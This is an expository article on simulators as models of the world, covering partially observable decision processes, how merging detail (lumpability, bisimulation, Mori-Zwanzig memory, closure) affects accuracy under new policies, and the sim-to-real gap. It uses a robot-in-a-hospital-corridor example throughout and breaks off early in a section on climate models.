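# Simulators as models of the world: merged detail, fixed agents and transfer to real use

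## What is a simulator, and in what sense is it a generative model?

A simulator is a program, or a model learned from data, that takes a state of the world, and possibly an action, and produces a next state. Repeating this step generates a possible course of events. Meteorologists use simulators to forecast storms, engineers use them to train robots before the robots operate in the real world, and social scientists use them to study crowds and markets. No simulator tracks everything. Its builder merges fine detail into coarser variables and usually decides in advance which parts of the world count as agents, meaning things that choose what to do. These decisions keep the simulator small enough to run, but either can make it wrong, often for one purpose while it remains good for another.

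A simulator might model a delivery robot crossing a hospital corridor with people walking through it. The *state* is the set of values the simulator tracks at one moment, in this case the positions and speeds of the robot and each person, and the positions of the walls and trolleys. An *action* is a command to the robot, such as a forward speed and a turning speed. The *dynamics* are the rule, often probabilistic, that gives the next state from the present state and the action. An *observation* is what the robot's sensors detect, which is always less than the full state. For example, a depth camera misses a nurse behind a trolley, and no sensor registers where she intends to go. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from the robot's observations so far.

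People are the hard part to simulate because they react to the robot. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video analysis of people and robots in transit spaces, describes an airport robot that stopped in the path of two groups of pedestrians. They hesitated, unsure whether the robot was yielding or about to go, and then walked around it on both sides. If it had kept moving, it would probably have been out of their way by the time they arrived.

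### The formal version

Researchers in robotics and in reinforcement learning (the training of a policy by trial, error and reward) write such a case down as a partially observable Markov decision process. In the notation of Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, this is a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{Z}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma).$$

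Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The dynamics $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ give the probability of each next state. $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of observations, and $\mathcal{O}(z_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each observation in a given state. The reward $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ is a number that encodes the task, such as a bonus for reaching the far door or a penalty for brushing against someone. The discount $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action.

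The robot cannot observe the state directly, so it chooses actions using a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over states that it updates from past actions and observations. The best policy $\pi$ maximizes the expected discounted reward, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathcal{R}(s_t, \pi(b_t))\big]$. In practice the belief is often just a compact vector of features computed from camera images and joint readings.

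Only part of this tuple belongs to the simulator. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey, keeps the reward, the discount and the policy outside the world model because they use its predictions. A simulator in this strict sense supplies $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{O}$, so the same simulated corridor can serve a robot that prioritizes speed or one that prioritizes caution.

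### Sampling forward, and asking about actions never taken

In statistics, a generative model describes how data come about and can be used to draw new cases. A simulator is a generative model in this sense. *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2019) defines a simulator as a program that takes parameters $\theta$, draws a series of hidden states $z_i$, each depending on $\theta$ and the earlier states, and then produces data $x$. In the corridor example, $\theta$ might hold typical walking speeds and the distance people like to keep from one another, the hidden states would be everyone's destinations and step-by-step movements, and $x$ would be the robot's sensor record. Two runs with the same $\theta$ but different random seeds produce different data, so the program implicitly defines a distribution $p(x \mid \theta)$, as described in *GenSBI* (2026),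 which presents software for simulation-based inference.

The word "implicitly" matters. To find how probable one particular record is, one would have to add up every hidden course of events that could have produced it:

$$p(x \mid \theta) = \int p(x, z \mid \theta)\, dz.$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a particle detector with billions of hidden variables. A user can generate many corridor crossings and still be unable to calculate the probability of any one of them. This makes it hard to check a simulator against reality, because the standard statistical methods need that probability. The traditional alternative is to compare summaries, such as the average crossing time, but Cranmer and colleagues point out that summaries lose information.

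Reinforcement learning uses the term in a narrower and more demanding sense. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which credits Kearns and Singh (1999), defines a "generative model or simulator" as something a learner can query with any state and any action to receive a random next state, drawn from the true dynamics. The learner does not have to reach the queried state first. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) compares this with two weaker kinds of access. Under online access, the learner can only start again or move forward, which is all it can do in the real world. Under local access, it can also return to a state it has already visited, which is easy in most simulators because the user can save and reload the state.

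A simulator is generative in two respects. It can produce new courses of events, and it can give an answer about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A model can do the first without being able to do the second. In a simulator, one can return a corridor to its state two seconds earlier and send the robot left instead of right, which is impossible in a real corridor.

### Prediction is not intervention

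Suppose engineers train a model on recordings of a robot that a skilled operator drove through the corridor. Half of the pedestrians intend to give way. The operator can identify them by their faces, which the recordings do not capture, and she drives on only in front of them. In the recordings, the path therefore always clears after she drives on, and a model that fits the data perfectly will predict that it always does. If a planner uses this model and drives on in front of everybody, and the people who did not intend to give way step aside one time in five, the path clears in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60 per cent, of cases. The model correctly predicts what happens when the operator chooses to drive on, but it overestimates how often driving on would cause a pedestrian to step aside.

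In the usual notation, $P(\text{next} \mid a)$ describes what follows when one sees action $a$, and $P(\text{next} \mid do(a))$ describes what follows when one sets the action to $a$ regardless of the circumstances. According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), learning the second from recorded data generally requires that no unrecorded factor influence both the choice of action and the outcome, and that the recordings contain enough of the alternative actions. The pedestrians' faces violate the first condition.

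*AnyGoal* (2026) spells out what can happen when the second condition fails. If the recorded actions came from a policy $\pi$, the data show how a state $s$ leads to a next state $s'$ on average over that policy's choices,

$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\,T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big],$$

and where $\pi$ nearly always chose the same action, a trained predictor can fit the data by reproducing $T^{\pi}$ and ignoring the action it receives. An operator who halts whenever someone comes within two metres leaves no evidence at all about what happens if the robot keeps going. Skill in the demonstrator makes this worse. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that skilled agents pick actions that already suit the scene, and recommends tests that hold the starting state fixed and change one action variable.

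Some learned models take no actions as input and simply continue a video from its first frames. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), these models average over whatever behaviour the data contain. Chu and colleagues require a learned predictor to respond to interventions, stay coherent over many steps and follow the laws of the domain before they call it a simulator. They stress that meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, a rollout (a simulated course of events) can be coherent throughout and still not change when the action does.

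The interventional question is easy to pose with a hand-written simulator, since the user sets the action and runs the dynamics. In *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024) simulated pedestrians with and without a term for the robot's influence on them and measured how far their paths shifted. The answer holds for the pedestrians in the model. They fitted the model's parameters to recorded trajectories, so the concerns about recorded data still apply.

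Leaving out the robot's influence altogether is known to cause navigation problems. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), nearly every system for navigating among people before 2010 first predicted where the people would go and then planned a path, as if the two were independent. Robots built this way were either too cautious, because the planner underestimated how much people cooperate, or too aggressive. Trautman cites an earlier experiment in which safety was three times worse than with a joint model of humans and robot. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that a robot can freeze even with perfect knowledge of everyone's trajectory if its planner has no model of cooperation. In a dense crowd, a gap often opens only once somebody starts to move into it.

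### Where the dynamics come from

The oldest way to specify a simulator's dynamics is to write them by hand, as in a physics engine, which computes how bodies move and collide from the laws of mechanics. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) is a current example that simulates robots among people, using physics-based scenes and a physically coherent whole-body controller for the pedestrians. But the pedestrians' paths come from a data-driven generator, and simulators commonly combine written rules and data in this way.

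The second way is to learn the dynamics. A world model is a learned simulator that an AI system uses to predict the results of its actions. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest recipe, which is to train a model $M_\theta$ to minimize its average squared error over single steps, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s' - M_\theta(s,a)\rVert^2$, where $s'$ is the state that actually followed. Larger systems predict images or compressed representations of them. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) names Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive environments, as a leading example.

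An agent-based model represents individuals separately and gives them rules to follow, and the group's behaviour results from their interaction. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) trains a robot among five simulated people and three obstacles. The people move according to a "social force" model, in which goals attract them and obstacles and other people repel them. These forces make them yield, slow down and step aside.

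Lastly, a language model can control the simulated people. In Smallville, a simulated town that Zidan and colleagues list among the applications of world models, a language model decides what each inhabitant does. *SocRATES* (2024) is a halfway case and closer to the corridor. A language model writes a tree of behaviour rules for each pedestrian beforehand, and an ordinary crowd simulator then executes the rules.

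### What the builder decides before the first run

In all four kinds of simulator, the builder makes choices that stay fixed in every run, including which variables to include and how finely to divide space and time. Aljalbout and colleagues report that robot simulators rarely include the battery, although a drop in its voltage weakens the motors. Replacing many fine states with one coarse state, which physicists call coarse-graining, reduces accuracy if the future of the coarse variables depends on the detail left out, and otherwise does no harm.

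The builder also chooses the agents, usually before the first step, and decides what each can see and do. In the five-person simulator just described, the simulated people cannot see the robot during training, so that the policy learns to take full responsibility for avoiding them. They can see it during testing, which makes the simulated corridor quite different. The rules can also leave out an action. *SocRATES* started from default behaviour trees that did not allow people and the robot to interact, and had to add gestures before a simulated pedestrian could wait for the robot to wave it through.

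Limited computing power forces these choices. Smaller time steps make a physics engine more accurate but slower. Interaction between agents adds even more computation, because the possible joint movements multiply with each agent. Trautman estimates that a planner needs on the order of $2^{2nT}$ samples to cover the joint movements of $n$ agents over $T$ steps. For five agents and ten steps that is $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, and a sixth agent multiplies it by about a million. This estimate applies to searching through joint plans; running a simulator forward once takes far less computation. Training also requires many runs, so a policy trained in a slow simulator gets little experience.

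### The reality gap and the performance gap

A simulator that leaves things out will differ from the system it stands for. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two differences that people often run together. The *reality gap* lies between the simulator and the real system, and has a part for the dynamics and a part for perception:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

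$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is some measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the averages run over situations from the real system. The *performance gap* concerns one policy. If $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of $\pi$ in environment $\mathcal{M}$, the gap between simulator $\mathcal{M}_s$ and reality $\mathcal{M}_r$ is

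$$G_{\text{perf}} = \big|\,J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\,\big|.$$

A small performance gap is not enough by itself, because a robot that never leaves its charging dock scores equally badly in simulation and in reality, which gives it a gap of zero.

Aljalbout and colleagues hold that the reality gap can't practically be removed, and doesn't need to be if the policy is robust to the differences. The formulas suggest why it doesn't need to be: the reality gap includes every discrepancy that $D$ measures, while the performance gap includes only those that change this policy's reward in the situations it encounters. If the simulated people swing their arms wrongly, for example, the robot's reward doesn't change.

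In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to guide a four-legged robot without a map to a goal in a building. One version of the simulator computed joint torques and contacts 240 times a second. The other had no physics and, once a second, moved the robot straight to where the commanded velocity would take it. On a real Spot robot in an office lobby, the policies trained without physics reached the goal in all 15 runs. Those trained with physics reached it in 40 or about 67 per cent of runs, depending on the simulator.

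A simulator without a gait is extremely unrealistic at the level of legs and joints. But the policy only issued velocities, which the manufacturer's own controller turned into steps on the real robot, so the policy never had to control the legs, the part the simulator got wrong. The policies trained with physics had learned the errors in the simulated physics, and commanded low speeds because the simulated gait, unlike the real one, could become unstable at high speed. The reality gap was perhaps not so large when measured in the variables the policy used, the position of the body once a second.

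The experiment does not separate the effect of realism from the effect of practice, because the simulator without physics ran so much faster that, in one comparison, its policies got ten times the experience in less than half the training time. Fifteen runs over five routes in one lobby is also a small sample. Truong and colleagues say that dexterous manipulation and walking control still need high-fidelity simulators.

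### A substitute or a test problem

How closely a simulator must match the real system depends on what the simulator is for. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (an essay last edited in July 2025) separates two uses. A "digital twin" is a substitute for one particular real system. Engineers train a policy in it and deploy that same policy, so the twin has to be close to a replica. A "vibe simulator" is a test problem for algorithms. It only has to capture the essential dynamics, because engineers discard the policy trained in it and keep the method, which they then apply to data from the real system.

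The essay's author came to the distinction through a misunderstanding. He suggested building a simulator for a project on wireless networks, and his collaborator objected that modelling the reflections of radio beams would be a huge research project. The collaborator was thinking of a twin, while the author wanted a simple sandbox to test whether the whole procedure, from data collection to final evaluation, worked at all. Passing that test doesn't guarantee that a procedure will work on the real network, but failing it can rule the procedure out before anyone spends months on it.

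The two uses differ in what the learner should be allowed to do. A twin is meant to escape the limits of the real system, so the learner may return to saved states. The builder of a test problem has to reproduce those limits, because otherwise the results are little guide to the real case. The essay applies this distinction to an old dispute over Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the difficult video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by resetting the emulator to states it had reached before. Critics called that cheating. The essay considers the resets legitimate if an accurate simulator will be available in the intended application, but not if the algorithm will have to learn in a real system, which can't be returned to a saved state.

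## When can detail be merged without changing the answer?

A coarse-graining is a function $\phi: \mathcal{S} \to \bar{\mathcal{S}}$ that assigns a coarse state $\phi(s)$ to each fine state $s$. A simulator of the hospital corridor might keep only two coarse states, "blocked" and "clear", and drop who is standing where.

### The exact condition

Consider a Markov process without actions, known as a Markov chain. Group its states into blocks, one for each coarse state. The grouping is safe if, for every two blocks $B_i$ and $B_j$ and every two states $s$ and $s'$ in $B_i$,

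$$\sum_{u \in B_j} T(u \mid s) = \sum_{u \in B_j} T(u \mid s').$$

All the states in a block must have the same total chance of moving into each other block. Which state they land on inside that block doesn't matter. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates Kemeny and Snell's theorem that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the blocks to form a Markov chain of their own from any starting point. The original chain is then called *lumpable*, and a simulator can track only the blocks without changing the answer to any question about them.

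Few groupings of states meet the condition for exact merging. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging typically destroys the Markov property, and *Inference of higher order substitution dynamics by Markov chain lumping* (2008), which merges states in a model of genetic change, says the condition never holds exactly in practice. Trying every grouping also quickly becomes impractical, because ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways and twenty states in about 52 trillion. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) therefore uses the eigenvectors of the table of transition probabilities to look for good groupings.

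### A blocked corridor

Suppose a person standing in the robot's way is either on the phone (state $a$) or watching the robot (state $b$). The builder merges both into a coarse state $A$, "blocked"; the other coarse state is $B$, "clear". The path clears within the next second with probability 0.1 from $a$ and 0.5 from $b$, so the grouping fails the condition. If people in the recordings spent half of the blocked time in each state, a coarse model fitted to those recordings will have a clearing probability of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3.

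Now engineers give the robot a chime. People look up when they hear it and spend 90 per cent of the blocked time watching the robot, so the path clears at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. People on the phone and people watching still move at their old rates. The chime has changed only how the blocked time is split between the two groups, and the coarse model has no variable for that split.

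Any fitted coarse rate is an average of this kind,

$$\bar{T}(\bar{s}' \mid \bar{s}) = \sum_{s \in \bar{s}} w(s) \sum_{s' \in \bar{s}'} T(s' \mid s),$$

where the weights $w(s)$ sum to 1 within each coarse state. The weights come from whatever policy produced the data.

A good fit to past data does not rule this out. Suppose people's attention shifts so quickly that in each second a person in the way is equally likely to be on the phone or watching, regardless of what they were doing before. Under the old policy, the path then clears with probability 0.3 in each second, however long it has been blocked. The coarse model is exactly right about all past recordings, including any held back for testing, but becomes wrong once the robot starts to chime. In economics, the Lucas critique describes a version of this problem in which people change their behaviour in response to a policy.

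If people stay as they are instead, the coarse process has a memory. A robot that comes upon a blocked corridor at a random moment has an even chance of facing either kind of person. Of the people on the phone, 90 per cent are still there a second later, compared with 50 per cent of those who were watching. The chance that the remaining person is on the phone has therefore risen to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, and the chance that the path clears in the next second has dropped from 0.3 to

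$$0.64 \times 0.1 + 0.36 \times 0.5 \approx 0.24.$$

After two seconds it is 0.19, after three it is 0.16, and it approaches 0.1 as the wait goes on. Knowing only that the state is "blocked" is no longer enough for a forecast, because the length of the wait gives information about the detail that the builder dropped.

If both rates had been 0.3, any mix of them would also give 0.3. The chime could not change the rate by changing the mix, and a long wait would give no useful information.

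In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) construct a similar case with two actions and four fine states, two of which they merge. If the agent acts at random, one action leads from the merged state to a particular neighbour half the time. Given the agent's previous state and action, the same move can be certain. But the agent can stay in the merged state for any number of steps by repeating the other action, and predicting its exit then requires remembering how it got in, so no fixed length of history is enough. Allen and colleagues also note that the weights shift while an agent is learning, because its policy keeps changing. They cite an earlier result that a learning algorithm with a guaranteed limit on its mistakes in the original problem can make arbitrarily many in the merged one.

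### Adding actions and rewards

For a simulator that someone will use to choose actions, the condition has to hold for each action separately, and merged states also have to pay the same reward. Two states $s$ and $s'$ may share a block if, for every action $a$ and every block $B$,

$$\mathcal{R}(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s',a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{u \in B} \mathcal{T}(u \mid s,a) = \sum_{u \in B} \mathcal{T}(u \mid s',a).$$

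This relation is called *bisimulation*. For any action, two bisimilar states have the same expected immediate reward and the same probability of leading to each block. The same argument applies at every later step, so a policy that is optimal in the merged model is also optimal in the detailed one.

Merging that looks harmless in a corridor can fail either part of the condition. Suppose the path clears at a rate of 0.3 while the robot waits, whether or not the person in the way is wearing headphones. A chime raises the rate to 0.8 for people without headphones and has no effect on the rest. The two groups can then be merged only if the robot can't chime. Or suppose the robot has a parcel to hand over and is rewarded only if the recipient is looking at the robot. People on the phone and people watching the robot then need separate states, even if they move aside equally often.

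Allen and colleagues call bisimulation very restrictive, because it has to hold under policies the agent may never use. One can instead require the match only under the agent's current policy, but then, as with the 0.3 model, the grouping has to change when the policy changes.

### Omitted variables return as memory and noise

The corridor's memory is an instance of a general result in statistical mechanics, the Mori-Zwanzig formalism. It concerns a system of equations from which a modeller wants to keep only some variables. A room shows how it works. Let $x$ be the temperature of the air and $y$ the temperature of the walls, each drifting towards the other:

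$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -h\,(x-y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -w\,(y-x).$$

A builder who wants to simulate only the air can solve the second equation for $y$ and put the solution into the first. The result is still exact:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -h\,x(t) \;+\; hw\int_0^t e^{-w(t-s)}\,x(s)\,ds \;+\; h\,e^{-wt}\,y(0).$$

The first term depends only on the current air temperature. The integral depends on all past air temperatures, because the walls still hold heat they took from the air earlier. The last term depends on how warm the walls were at the start, which a model of the air alone doesn't include, so it acts as noise. If the walls are so thin that they follow the air temperature almost at once ($w$ is large), the integral depends almost entirely on the latest air temperatures, and the builder can safely leave the walls out of the model.

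Mori and Zwanzig's identity gives the same three parts (present, memory and noise) for far larger and nonlinear systems. *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory* stresses that the memory and the noise follow from the original equations and are not added artificially. Simply averaging away the missing variables will generally give wrong results. *Non-Markovian Closure Models for Large Eddy Simulations using the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (2016) applies the identity to turbulent flow and also states that "coarse-graining leads to memory effects".

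How much memory a model needs depends on which variables its builder keeps. *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) reports cases where a simulation is inaccurate without the memory term, even though that term is very small. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) describes a simulation of two joined insulin molecules coming apart, where a single memory term was enough. Memory fades quickly in that simulation because the retained variables capture most of the slow motion. Clouds are a harder case for weather modellers because they are smaller than the grid cells but affect the weather that the grid resolves.

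The result also applies to learned simulators. *Memory-Conditioned Flow-Matching for Stable Autoregressive PDE Rollouts* (2026) points out that a network that receives only the present values of the retained variables cannot become exact through training unless the memory and noise terms both vanish. The usual fix is to give the network a record of the past.

But a record of the past does not solve the problem of the new policy. In the corridor where people stay as they are, a model with memory would correctly learn to lower its forecast from 0.3 to 0.24 after a second's wait. With the chime in use and 90 per cent of people watching, the true figure after the same wait is about 0.43. The model would still forecast 0.24, because it learned from the old mix of people.

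Restoring the missing variable corrects both errors, because the rates from $a$ and $b$ never changed. *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) derives the memory from the behaviour of the coarse variables alone, then uses it to calculate the smallest number of hidden variables that would make the description complete. The room needs one hidden variable, the temperature of the walls.

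### Three meanings of closure

A coarse description is *closed* if its future depends only on its own variables. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) distinguish three versions of this idea and prove how they relate. They compare a closed description to a computer program. A programmer whose script adds two numbers can ignore the electrons in the transistors, because the result depends only on the numbers.

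*Informational closure* concerns prediction. Write $S$ for the fine process and $\bar{S}$ for the coarse one. The coarse process is informationally closed if

$$I(\text{past of } S\,;\ \text{future of } \bar{S} \mid \text{past of } \bar{S}) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who already knows the coarse history can't improve a forecast of the coarse future by looking at the fine detail.

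Two fine histories belong to the same class if they lead to the same probabilities for the coarse future, and coarse histories are grouped by the same rule. A process is *causally closed* if the two sets of classes match one to one. Every difference that matters to the coarse future is then visible at the coarse level.

*Computational closure* compares the simplest machines that could generate the fine and coarse processes. Each state of such a machine represents all the histories that give the same forecast. The coarse process is computationally closed if merging states of the fine process's machine produces the coarse process's machine.

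Causal and informational closure are equivalent. If $\phi$ depends only on the present fine state, either implies computational closure, but the converse is false. Rosas and colleagues give a chain of four states in which 1 and 3 always lead to 1 or 2, at random, while 2 and 4 always lead to 3 or 4. If 1 is merged with 2 and 3 with 4, and all four states are equally likely at the start, the coarse sequence looks like tosses of a fair coin. A coin is about the simplest machine there is, so the process is computationally closed. But it is not informationally closed, because anyone who knows the fine state can predict the next toss with certainty.

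Two kinds of lumpability explain the difference. A Markov chain is strongly lumpable if it meets Kemeny and Snell's condition, which guarantees that merging leaves a Markov chain for every starting mix of fine states. It is weakly lumpable if merging leaves a Markov chain for at least one starting mix. For a stationary Markov chain that can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle, strong lumpability implies informational and causal closure. Weak lumpability corresponds to computational closure when applied to the states of the fine process's machine. The corridor where attention shifts every second is only weakly lumpable. Its coarse model is a Markov chain with a rate of 0.3 as long as the mix stays even, but the chime breaks it. So computational closure alone does not guarantee that a simulator stays accurate under a new policy.

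Rosas and colleagues say that their causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only if the fine description includes everything relevant. If it doesn't, as when the corridor recordings missed the pedestrians' faces, causal closure concerns only the best forecast from the available data.

One of their case studies, taken from earlier work, models $n$ refugees moving among $L$ places. At each step a person leaves with a probability that depends on the place, then picks a neighbouring place with a probability that depends on that place and on the route. Aid agencies want to know how many people will arrive at each camp, not which ones. Under certain conditions the next headcounts depend only on the present ones, so simulating the headcounts directly gives exactly the same forecasts. The full model's computation grows in proportion to $n$, while the reduced model's depends mainly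 on $L$, which is usually far smaller. The reduction relies on treating people in the same place as interchangeable. If those who had waited longest were the most likely to leave, the present headcounts would no longer be enough to predict the next ones.

### Merging states that are only nearly alike

Since exact closure is rare, most builders merge states that differ a little and accept some error. Abel (2020) argues in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that a good abstraction should still allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and make planning or learning faster, but need not reproduce the fine model.

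The error has a ceiling. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, measure how unlike the merged states are with two numbers. The first, $\epsilon_R$, is the largest difference in reward between two states that share a coarse state. The second, $\epsilon_T$, is the largest difference in their chances of reaching the various coarse states, added up over those states. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the merged model's estimate of the best achievable value is off by at most

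$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\epsilon_T\,\frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}\right].$$

The bracket is the error from a single step, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ accounts for how that error accumulates over later steps. The bound can't hold without this division, which Zhang and colleagues omit. If two merged states last forever, one with a reward of 0 at every step and the other with a reward of 1, the error in their values far exceeds the difference in a single reward when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

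Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for every second the corridor is clear, that a cleared corridor stays clear, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9, so no state can be worth more than 10. If the two kinds of people clear the path at rates of 0.29 and 0.31, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.04 and the bound is 1.8, while the actual error from using 0.3 for both is about 0.07. With the original rates of 0.1 and 0.5, the bound is 36, which is uninformative because no value can exceed 10. The true values are then 4.7 for a person who stays on the phone and 8.2 for one who keeps watching, while the merged model gives 7.3 for both. These bounds cover the worst case and are often very loose. An error in estimated value also harms the robot's performance only if it makes the wrong action look best.

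A finer tool is the *bisimulation metric*, which gives each pair of states a distance instead of a verdict:

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |\mathcal{R}(s,a) - \mathcal{R}(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(\mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big).$$

$W_d$ is the smallest total of probability moved times distance $d$ that turns one distribution of next states into the other. Although $d$ is defined in terms of $W_d$, which itself depends on $d$, exactly one $d$ satisfies the definition. Bisimilar states have distance zero, and the optimal values of any two states differ by at most $d(s,s')/(1-\gamma)$.

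Such distances make it possible to trade size against loss. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, borrows the method from the theory of data compression, where an engineer decides how many bits to spend for a given loss of quality. His abstraction assigns fine states to coarse ones with certain probabilities and does the same for actions. It minimizes

$$I(\bar{S};S) + \lambda\, I(\bar{A};S,A \mid \bar{S}) + \beta\,\bar{\Delta}.$$

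The first two terms measure the information retained about states and actions, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average distance between a state-action pair and the representative that replaces it. A larger $\beta$ produces a finer model. Rosas also proves that the error in estimated value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of two parts, one from not yet having solved the coarse problem and one from the coarseness itself. He therefore proposes starting with a coarse model and refining it once the first part has fallen to the size of the second, because more practice at the same resolution would then help little.

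He tested the rule on small standard problems. In Four Rooms the agent navigates, in Taxi it picks up and drops off passengers, and in DoorKey it must fetch a key before it can open a door. The table shows the share of state-action pairs that each method retained. For approximate merging, the figure is an effective number calculated from the information retained at the first resolution whose policy was optimal.

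| Problem | State-action pairs | Exact merging of states | Exact merging of states and actions | Approximate merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 |

Exact bisimulation of states did not reduce the detail in any of the first three tests, even though two-thirds or more of it was not needed to act optimally. Exact bisimulation preserves the value of every action in every state, including actions that no sensible policy would take. In a fourth test, on keeping a ring of computers running, the fraction of detail needed to get 99 per cent of the best return fell as the ring grew.

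These problems are all small enough to solve without abstraction, and Rosas presents them as a proof of principle. The method needs distances between state-action pairs, which depend on the fine dynamics. For a large system, the builder would have to estimate these distances from samples, which Rosas leaves to future work.

### Does the right level of detail depend on the task?

Modellers often hold that a level of detail can only be right for a particular task. Bisimulation supports this view because its definition includes the reward, so the robot with a parcel needs a distinction that the robot passing through doesn't. So does the work of Truong and colleagues, whose simulator without leg physics worked well for navigation but would be useless for learning to walk. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* extends the point to systems without rewards, where different questions about the same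 system call for different groupings, only some of which produce a Markov chain.

The compression results fit this view. The detail Rosas could discard was mostly about states in Four Rooms, mostly about actions in Taxi, and about both in DoorKey. But these problems differ in their dynamics as well as their goals, so the results don't show what changing the task alone would do.

One objection is that some levels are closed regardless of what the simulator is used for. Neither the condition for lumpability nor any of the three definitions of closure includes a reward. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a gas in two connected chambers, where at each step one of $n$ molecules is picked at random and moved to the other chamber with probability $q$. If the first chamber holds $z$ molecules, that count falls by one with probability $qz/n$, regardless of which molecules they are or how they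 were arranged at the start. A simulator that tracks only the count therefore gives exact results for the average, the fluctuations and the time until a chamber empties.

Researchers can also look for such levels without choosing a task first. Allen and colleagues trained a network on images of a 6 × 6 grid, without reward, to identify the action taken between two successive images and to tell real pairs of successive images from fake ones. An agent that later used the resulting coarse states learned as well as one that received its exact position. The method assumes that each image is enough to determine the true state, which isn't guaranteed for a camera in a crowded corridor.

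Closure means that the merged detail isn't needed to predict the next coarse state, but it doesn't tell a builder which level to use. A map that sends every state to a single coarse state is closed but useless, and a network trained only to predict its own next coarse state can learn exactly that map. Many systems also have several closed levels. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker on a network of tightly knit communities whose path is closed at the level of single nodes, of communities, and of community sizes. Someone who wants to know which community the walker will visit can use the level of communities but not the level of community sizes. Similarly, a count of molecules doesn't help someone who has to track one of them.

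The task therefore determines which closed level to use, but it doesn't affect whether a level is closed unless it adds new actions, as the chime did. If a simulator has to serve purposes nobody has listed yet, the safest choice is a level that is closed under all the available actions and keeps the variables people are likely to ask about. Usually no such level exists, so every merger causes some error, and a builder needs to know what the simulator is for to decide which errors are acceptable.

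## What do weather and climate models show about leaving out fine detail?

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a three-dimensional grid and calculates temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at each grid point from equations for fluid motion, radiation and energy. In the models used for long-term projections, the points are more than 25 kilometres apart horizontally. A thunderstorm fits between two points, and a cloud droplet is about a billion times smaller than the distance between them.

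Such a grid isn't closed, because the averages for a cell don't determine what its clouds will do. Suppose two cells have the same average humidity. In one, the air is equally moist throughout and no cloud forms. In the other, most of the moisture sits in one corner, where it condenses and falls as rain. The modeller can't ignore the difference, since clouds reflect sunlight and carry heat and moisture upwards.

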